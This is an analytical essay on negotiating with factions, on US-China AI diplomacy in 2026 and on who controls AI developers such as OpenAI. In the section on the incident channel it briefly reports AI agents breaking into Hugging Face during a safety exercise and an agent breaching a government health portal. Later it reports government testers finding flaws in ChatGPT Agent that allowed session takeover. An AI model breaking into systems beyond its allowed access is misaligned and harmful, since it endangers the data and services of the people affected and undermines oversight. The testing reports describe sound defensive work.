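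Most of the apparent conflict between the studies arises because they measured different things. Suppose that a government faces three rebel groups. In any year, it has a 10 per cent chance of fighting each group that has signed an agreement and a 50 per cent chance of fighting each group that has not. The chance of any fighting is about 27 per cent if all three sign and about 78 per cent if only one does, but a signatory's own risk is 10 per cent in both cases. A partial agreement can therefore hold while the wider war continues, which is consistent with both Nilsson's results and David Cunningham's.

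Kathleen Cunningham's results suggest that a government can often win over one faction with a small concession that leaves the others unsatisfied. An outside party can accept such a partial agreement if it mainly needs one group to stop fighting, but the excluded groups matter much more if it needs the whole war to end.

### Ministries and companies

Nilsson's ratios don't transfer to ministries or companies. The study covers armed groups that had fought a government, and each could keep a separate peace because it controlled its own fighters. Many agreements with a government or company can't be kept by one faction alone. B's regulator can adopt a common inspection form without the military's consent, but it can't deliver 42 days of inspections if soldiers control the gates. Leaders of organisations can also dismiss opponents, and opponents can resign, which changes both the threat they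 pose and how to address it.

The reasoning transfers better to ministries and companies. A ministry that loses an argument can still delay permits, leak documents or appeal to a court. INSS's *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace* notes that opponents in democracies may use institutions, legal mechanisms and the media when they are unable to use force. If a company leaks during negotiations, the other side has to judge whether the chief executive was unable to prevent the leak or allowed it, a question that Kydd and Walter's government also faces after an attack. People in offices also fear that a rival will control the benefits. If an outside party gives all its information and access to one department, the others may oppose an agreement whose terms they would otherwise accept.

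### When influence becomes interference

Governments often regard foreign dealings with their internal factions as interference. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) gives diplomats a duty "not to interfere in the internal affairs" of the country where they serve. It also requires them to conduct official business with or through the foreign ministry, or another ministry the two governments have agreed on. Ross's conversations with Tarasenko were consistent with the second requirement because Tarasenko worked for the foreign minister.

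The Convention doesn't define interference, and it says a diplomat's functions include negotiating with the host government and lawfully learning about conditions in the country. An ambassador may therefore ask a legislator how a vote will go, but paying for the legislator's campaign would be hard to defend. In practice the host government decides what counts as interference, since it can expel a diplomat without giving a reason. Article 41 applies only to people with diplomatic privileges and immunities, so it doesn't cover most scientists, companies and campaign groups.

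Domestic laws cover some of them. In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for citizens to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Read literally, the Act might have covered the NRDC's project with Velikhov, but prosecutors have brought only two cases under it, both before the Civil War, and won neither. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which matters more in practice, requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose their activities and payments, with some exemptions. Britain opened its own register of foreign influence in July 2025.

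Legality doesn't determine whether a method is fair to the people it affects. If country A publishes its evidence that inspections are safe, B's military can examine and answer it. If A secretly pays a newspaper in B to print the same evidence, readers can still judge the argument, but they don't know that a foreign government chose it, and they might trust it less if they did. If A forges a report to make the military's objections look false, readers can't judge the argument at all. Secret funding wrongs people less than forgery does, but both methods depend on hiding something the audience would want to know.

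Secrecy is sometimes easier to justify. A contact may face prison if his government learns that he spoke to foreigners, and hiding his name protects him without misleading anyone about the merits of the deal. Hiding a payment to him is harder to justify, because his colleagues would want to know about it when they weigh his advice.

A common reply to the charge of interference is that every negotiation affects the other side's politics. If A offers money for secure storage, it helps the officers who wanted compensation and disappoints those who wanted no inspections. If it makes no offer, it helps the second group. Even inviting someone to a meeting raises their standing. A can't avoid having some influence, so the objection can't be to influence alone.

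That reply justifies less than negotiators sometimes want. A may know that its offer will help the regulator's career, but it can make the same offer to whoever runs the agency, and B's government is free to refuse. Secretly paying for the regulator's promotion would deny B's government that choice. An outside party can also ask whether it would accept the same treatment. The United States has used wedge strategies itself, and American analysts study how to resist them. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) reports on a seminar about Chinese and Russian efforts to weaken American alliances, where Crawford spoke first.

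## The United States and China on AI

Chim Lee, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, thinks Chinese leaders see President Donald Trump as a check on harder-line people in Washington, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, HeadTopics' compilation of Singaporean news reports. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and the American side says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Many of the people who would have to carry out these agreements work for agencies that played no visible part in the talks.

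### Who can decide, block or carry out an agreement

Trump can make an informal agreement on AI without the Senate's approval, because only a treaty requires it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks, but his department controls little of what such an agreement would cover. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and runs the government's institute for testing AI models. The armed forces would have to apply any limit on military AI.

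Congress can't vote down an informal agreement, but it can pass laws that make one harder or easier to keep. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, adding to the disputes between the two governments. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement in the American military. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, reports that neither has passed (Frudd, 2026).

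Much less is publicly known about Beijing. Xi leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so he has formal authority over every Chinese body in the table. Chinese agencies rarely argue in public, so it is hard to know which of his subordinates could delay an agreement he wanted. In November 2026 the foreign and commerce ministries both opposed new American chip controls, according to Global Times (2026), a party newspaper. An outsider can't tell from this whether the two ministries also agree in private.

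| Body | Power over an AI agreement | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington** | | | |
| President | Decide, overrule | Agreed the 2026 outcomes with Xi | How far he would overrule Commerce or the military for the sake of AI talks |
| Treasury | Negotiate | Led the September talks | Whether other departments accept its lead on AI |
| Commerce | Carry out, block | Writes the chip export rules | Would supply experts for exchanges on testing |
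| Defence and intelligence agencies | Carry out, inform | Run military AI and assess Chinese activity | Might resist a broad limit on autonomous weapons |
| Congress | Block by law, provide money | Has bills on chip equipment and military AI before it | Whether it would require companies to report incidents |
| **Beijing** | | | |
| Xi and the party leadership | Decide, overrule | Xi agreed the 2026 outcomes with Trump | Whose advice on AI Xi follows |
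| Vice-Premier He Lifeng's economic team | Negotiate | Discussed AI in the September talks | How far its mandate on AI goes |
| Foreign ministry | Coordinate, inform | Publishes China's lists of outcomes | Whether other agencies follow its lead |
| Economic, technology and internet regulators | Carry out | Regulate Chinese AI companies | Would collect companies' incident reports |
| Military | Carry out, perhaps block | Answers to Xi through the Central Military Commission | Its view of limits on autonomous weapons |

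After the September summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said diplomatic channels should coordinate while the two militaries kept up a regular dialogue, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state media supplement in the Los Angeles Times. Departments responsible for trade, finance and law enforcement would strengthen their own contacts. Wang didn't mention the agencies that regulate AI. He was also describing his own ministry's importance, so "coordinate" could mean that the ministry actually controls the others or only that it claims to.

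### Geneva, Lima and the scientists' meetings

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. China also sent people from the agencies responsible for economic planning, industry, science and the internet, which is the best public evidence of who in Beijing has a stake in AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

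In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. But it was specific, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

Scientists had been meeting unofficially since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" for AI. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

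Unofficial ideas reach a government through people its officials trust, and Yao may be one of them. Xi sent him a public letter of praise in June 2024, which is evidence of Yao's standing but doesn't show that Xi adopted his views on AI. Xi now says that AI must always remain under human control. This is consistent with the scientists' red lines, but it is so general that he could have taken it from almost anywhere. The Central Committee's resolution traced the seismic monitoring project from the dialogues to an official in 1986, but no public document does the same for this idea.

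### The meetings in Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) published two days later adopted China's phrase for the relationship, "constructive" strategic stability. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American institute, found few major new deals.

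American agencies were acting against Chinese interests around the same time, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The State Department sanctioned three companies over satellite images that had helped Iran, and the Treasury sanctioned refineries that bought Iranian oil. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against a California mayor accused of acting as a Chinese agent. Prosecutors and sanctions officials have their own timetables, and some may not have waited for the summit, so these actions were not necessarily a coordinated attempt to put pressure on China.

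AI became a proper subject of negotiation in September, in talks that were mainly about trade. Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that they discussed creating a channel for concerns about AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in one sentence at the end.

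Bessent and He were well placed to negotiate because they were already working together on tariffs, and each reported to his leader on a subject the leader cared about. However, neither runs an AI laboratory, an agency that regulates AI companies, or an army. Because AI is on the same agenda as tariffs, a trade dispute over soybeans could also delay talks on autonomous cyberattacks.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

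### One dialogue with two names

The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in a second *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China*. The *Fact Sheet* said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, rather than "artificial intelligence". The list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), calls the same dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Financial Express' *US-China talks* shows that the two leaders had each used his own term when they spoke at the White House on 24 September.

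The two governments could use different names for the technology because they published separate lists and, as far as is known, signed no common text. Apart from the technology's name, the two lists describe the dialogue's purpose in the same words, an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". The name imposes no duty, so each government could choose the one that suited its audience at home. The mismatch between "treaty" and "agreement" in the SALT texts of 1971 mattered more, because those words described what the governments were promising to conclude.

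The difference in names could matter once officials have to decide what counts as an incident. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so for now the two names probably cover the same systems. But an American official who wanted to withhold a warning could later argue that an ordinary program had caused the problem and that the agreement covered only the most advanced systems. A written definition would prevent this, whichever name the agreement used.

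The lists differed on other subjects too. The White House said that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese ministry said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. In May the White House had also announced a shared goal of ridding North Korea of nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements did not affirm this goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The two governments had thus repeatedly published different accounts before their more serious disagreement over Shenzhen.

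### What the incident channel needs

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent made the incident channel his priority in the pre-summit talks. Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

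Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, an American government broadcaster, that each government would first have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and each would probably need technical staff to handle this. A likely reason for notifying the other government is an AI agent breaking into computers in that country. Recently, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

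Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems.

An alert has to pass through several organisations and officials, and any of them can stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company reports a dangerous incident seven times in ten. The responsible agency recognises its importance eight times in ten, senior officials agree to tell China six times in ten, and the message reaches the right person in Beijing nine times in ten. Only about 30 per cent of such incidents would produce a useful warning. If the governments had agreed in advance that duty officers could send certain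 alerts without senior officials' permission, the figure would rise to about 50 per cent.

Senior officials would have reasons to hesitate before sending a warning, since it would reveal to a rival what an American system can do and how its developer lost control of it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The receiving government must also decide whether to believe the message, because a state that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could call it an accident. Early reports of minor incidents would help, because the receiver could compare them with its own records and learn whether the sender was usually truthful.

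### Treasury and Commerce in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Most of the American experts on such testing work for the Commerce Department, which Bessent was publicly criticising within three days.

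Bessent's complaint concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and that some people suspected of passing them to China. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, an Associated Press report, quote him as saying he was "frustrated". He said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but Commerce "has the pen". If he was right, Commerce could block a restriction that four other agencies wanted, because it wrote the rule. Commerce did not immediately respond. The New York Times had reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, resisted tighter limits on chip sales.

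Bessent said he was frustrated because Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. A week later, Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which is newer and better than the H100. He may have misspoken the first time. If not, he gave two versions of the presidential instruction he was demanding that others obey.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. HeadTopics reports that the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

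American media reported that Trump had meanwhile put off tougher limits. When reporters asked him on the day of the announcement about divisions in his administration, he said you wouldn't want to "insult China just before you get there". Chinese officials could infer that Trump had approved the rule to gain an advantage in Shenzhen, that he had accepted a milder measure to quiet his own critics, or that Commerce had acted mainly to protect itself from the scandal over Nvidia. Analysts quoted by HeadTopics thought the quarrel looked more like a power struggle inside the administration than a wider confrontation with China.

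The rule did not break any published American promise, since neither of the September lists mentions chip controls. But it showed Beijing the limits of what it could gain from good relations with Trump. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to use the calmer relationship to forestall new tariffs and export controls. China responded with restraint. Xi's government left chips out of its account of the meeting, and Xi said the two sides should manage the differences they could not yet resolve.

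Bessent played down the dispute after the meeting. He said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the second might cover only the decision to start an attack.

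The Chinese account is much more general. Global Times reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. No written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

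Xi may have agreed to a general principle that Bessent then made more specific. Xi may also have accepted the whole sentence but not yet cleared it with his military, or Beijing may have seen no advantage in publishing it. The Americans could find out more by asking the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm one agreed sentence in writing, as both governments did for nuclear weapons in 2024. If the ministry refused, Washington would know not to rely on the sentence, though Xi might still have agreed to it.

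Confirming the sentence would still leave most of the work undone. Centrum.cz asks whether approving a whole operation would count as human involvement, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would apply the agreement or check compliance.

Both militaries have reasons to prefer a loose definition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. In September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Commanders in either country could accept human approval for large operations but object to requiring it for every target, and Bessent, who announced the agreement, has no authority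 over any of them.

Trump's statements each suited a different audience, and a Chinese official reading all of them would learn little about the terms he would accept. During the summit in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulations for safety, and on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails", according to Frudd.

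### Jensen Huang and the use of company chiefs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until 12 November, attended the summits in Beijing and Washington. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers want, and Huang reportedly had a close relationship with Lutnick. Reuters documents that he was at the summits but doesn't report that he carried messages between the governments, so his role as a go-between is partly an inference from his access.

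Someone in Huang's position can tell both governments useful things, such as how many chips Chinese companies would buy and how soon they could make their own. He can commit his company to follow a licence but can't promise that Commerce will grant one. He also has money at stake in that decision because Nvidia gains from sales to China, and the Chinese government, too, objects to American export controls. This overlap of interests is ordinary business and implies no secret arrangement, but it gives American officials a reason to check his estimates against a source that doesn't sell chips.

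In November the New York Times reported that Huang had had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American security services suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless" and "a smear". Before Huang resigned, Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, and that he would cooperate with an internal review. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter.

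Megaspeed has bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to *Bessent says Commerce Department responsible for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, a longer version of the Associated Press report. In 2025 the company faced separate accusations of illegally shipping advanced chips into China. It said in December that there was "no evidence" of this, and in November 2026 that it took its obligations under export law extremely seriously. AFP's *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay in curbing Nvidia chip flow* (2026) reports Bessent's complaint that attention to Huang's private life had distracted people from Nvidia's business dealings.

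Even if none of these allegations is true, the case shows a weakness of such intermediaries. Huang's usefulness depended on his job and on both governments' trust, and he lost the job within days. Unlike an ambassador, who leaves behind an embassy with files and a deputy, a chief executive who has dealt personally with presidents and ministers may leave no record of what he told them. Governments can reduce the damage by sending an official to take notes at meetings and by asking several companies the same questions.

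### Whether the talks reached the right people

The table compares the channels by the people they are known to have included. Secret contacts may have gone further.

| Channel | People it reached | People it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Diplomats and officials from several relevant agencies | Leaders willing to order a second round |
| Scientists' dialogues | Respected researchers, some with official contacts | Officials who would adopt their proposals |
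| Bessent and He Lifeng | Trusted negotiators with access to their leaders | AI testers, regulators and the militaries |
| Leaders' meetings, 2026 | The two people who can overrule everyone else | The officials who would write and apply the rules |
| Incident channel | Nobody named in public | Duty officers, technical staff and companies |

Supporters of leader-level talks can point to Geneva. The delegation there included more of the right agencies than any known meeting in 2026 but achieved less, perhaps because nobody above it insisted on continuing. Leaders can also settle disputes between agencies. By Bessent's account, four agencies tried for months to persuade Commerce and failed, and only Trump had authority over all five. In China, Xi is the obvious person to make the military and the civilian regulators accept the same rule. Xi's visit to Washington also gave Bessent and He a deadline,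 and they had an AI channel ready for it.

One argument against this view is that the meetings have produced little. After three of them, the two governments have announced a dialogue, a channel with no known staff and a military understanding that only one of them has described. Biden and Xi made a clearer promise on nuclear weapons in a single meeting in 2024. Leaders' promises also depend on who is in office. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump cannot legally be elected president again, and his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections.

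Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He said China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to concede much. If he is right, critics of the summits are comparing them with agreements that nobody could have reached. But McGuire's argument doesn't explain why the two governments could not at least name the people who will answer an alert, which would concede very little.

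The evidence so far supports having the leaders start the work and technical officials carry it out. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each side to explain which dangers it sees and what it can do about them at home. Both governments promised an exchange in November. Reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' conversation and Bessent's summary of it but don't identify any technical officials who met.

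Trump has since said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian news report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). American planners had treated the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between the two since at least July, according to unnamed sources in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026). Trump and Xi will have trade to settle first. The tariff cuts announced in September are unfinished, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thinks progress is much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, so AI may get little of the leaders' time. Officials could still exchange the names of duty officers before Miami and send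 a test message in each direction. If they don't, Trump and Xi could ask about that part of their September agreement at the summit.

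## Who holds power in an AI developer and how outsiders reach them

American officials can't warn Beijing about an accident that an AI company has kept secret. Whether the company reports it depends on people who may disagree with each other, as they did at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in November 2023. Much of that dispute is now on record because OpenAI's leaders answered questions under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who owns a competing developer. Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose and lost in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the court dismissed his claims because he filed them too late, and The Decoder notes that the jury never ruled on the allegations themselves.

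### How OpenAI's board lost

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business. Investors had no seats on it, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of developing AI to benefit humanity. On 17 November four of the board's six members voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed him.

One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. In his October 2025 testimony, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He thought removal was not feasible until several directors left and the remaining majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He then wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request and sent it to them by disappearing email. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

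The secrecy stopped Altman from organising against the plan, but it also kept the directors from learning how the staff would react. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board had made interim chief executive, and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or else the executives would quit. Nearly all the employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned.

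Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning that OpenAI's board would dismiss Sam Altman, even though Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. He testified that directors gave him no clear reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Fearing a mass departure from OpenAI, he tried to hire Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The American Bazaar reports that within 24 hours Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ them and many of their colleagues.

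Microsoft's job offer made the employees' letter threatening to leave OpenAI more believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee's job and shares are worth 10 to her if OpenAI holds together and 2 if it falls apart, and a job elsewhere is worth 3. She will leave only if she thinks the chance that OpenAI holds together is below 12.5 per cent. If Microsoft's offer raises the value of leaving to 6, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. Each colleague who threatens to leave also lowers her estimate of OpenAI's chances, making her more likely to leave.

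The board reinstated Altman within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him resigned. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's return, though one of Musk's lawyers called Nadella "instrumental" in it. Nadella hardly needed to demand it, because once the staff had another employer to go to, the directors risked having legal authority over a company with few people left in it.

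That may also explain why the board gave way even though one director was apparently prepared to see OpenAI collapse. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would contradict its mission. Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. But the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the board would have had no say over it.

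The directors had the power to decide, but needed a form of ratification from the staff. They might have got it by choosing a successor the staff supported, explaining the decision publicly and telling Microsoft in advance. Each of these steps would have meant telling more people, which risked warning Altman.

Their evidence was also weaker than it looked. Sutskever took most or all of his screenshots from Murati, and it "didn't occur to" him to check her accounts with several of the people they concerned. He later called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". He blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience in board matters.

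### Why "safety against commerce" is only part of it

Newspapers often described the dispute as a contest between people worried about safety and people who wanted to sell products. Some evidence supports this. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported at the time that the dismissal followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without anyone telling the board.

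With a different emphasis, Toner testified that the decision had no single cause but concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Altman called himself honest and said there had been misunderstandings. A law firm reviewed the events for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but it is close to Toner's account.

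Several people fit neither side. Murati said Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But she wanted him to stay as chief executive because she feared the company would collapse without him. Sutskever argued for Altman's dismissal, then signed the letter calling for his return to save the company from destruction, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). OpenAI's lawyers used recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, another director who voted against Altman, to show that OpenAI's leaders thought it needed huge outside investment, The American Bazaar (2026) reports.

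The directors who removed Altman disagreed about what should follow. That weekend they held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the others as much more supportive, so an outside party that had counted him and Toner as one safety faction would have been wrong within two days. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

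The witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts. Altman was defending his job, Murati now runs her own AI company, and Sutskever estimated his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. Their testimony is most convincing where it was awkward for them, such as when Sutskever admitted that he had not checked his claims.

### Control in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each let a body outside ordinary management choose some or all of the company's directors. Google DeepMind has no such body.

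| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can stop a release on safety grounds | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Management, or a safety committee of the Foundation's board | Almost the same people sit on the Foundation's board and the company's |
| Anthropic | A trust can elect a majority, shareholders elect the rest | Management and the board, under the company's own policy | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers |
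| Google DeepMind | It has no independent board; shareholders elect the board of Alphabet, Google's parent | Google's management, advised by internal review groups | No body outside Alphabet's chain of command has a veto |

OpenAI's current structure dates from October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, testified in May 2026 that every one of the Foundation's eight directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. If the committee wanted to halt a release against the company's wishes, Kolter would be seeking support from Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board.

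Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, so they don't profit directly when it grows. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic without getting voting shares, but they also supply much of its computing power, which may give them more influence than votes would. Google DeepMind's chief executive reports to Google's chief executive. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, without success. Outsiders who convince DeepMind's safety researchers must still convince people at Google who are also responsible for its advertising and cloud businesses.

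No board or trust at these companies has since tried to overrule a chief executive whom most of the staff supported, so nobody knows whether the new rules would hold any better than the old ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been moving towards selling shares to the public, which would add thousands of investors with a claim on the directors' attention.

### Attorneys general and the courts

State attorneys general have probably had more effect on a developer's structure than any other outsiders. OpenAI was a charity registered in Delaware with its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states oversee charitable assets. They could have gone to court to block a restructuring, which gave them leverage over OpenAI's directors and lawyers, who needed an answer from them before investors would feel secure.

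In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Investors wanted a simpler company, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could sharply reduce its planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

The two offices conditionally let the revised plan go ahead that October. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee could stop a release, and on safety questions the directors had to consider the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general of major changes. Investors also got much of what they wanted. GeekWire reports that the restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns.

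The conditions depend on the foundation being active enough to use its powers. Under cross-examination, Nadella said he knew of no full-time employees at the non-profit before March 2026. The attorneys general can ask questions themselves, but they have many other charities to supervise, and few of their staff can judge whether a model is safe to release. They also could not repeat the bargain with Anthropic or Google, because neither began as a charity.

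Musk's lawsuit used the same history with much less success. He wanted a court to remove Altman and return OpenAI to non-profit status. The suit produced valuable evidence, but Musk had a competing business to promote, which gave OpenAI an easy reply.

### Evaluators and government testers

Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. They deal mainly with safety staff and the researchers who set up their access. Few can force a company to do anything, so they rely on finding problems it would prefer to fix or would be embarrassed to see published.

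Government testers have had clear successes in getting specific technical faults fixed. In 2025 the American government's testing centre, part of the network of institutes described earlier, found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could combine them to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. British government testers found faults in the same product's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response. The staff who received these reports wanted to know about the faults, and correcting them took little effort.

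A finding that a model should not be released at all would be harder to act on, because managers would have to give up revenue and safety staff would have to argue with colleagues who had spent months on the launch. Government testers might have more influence if their findings counted in a release decision. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a system for examining advanced models before release, but companies take part voluntarily, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

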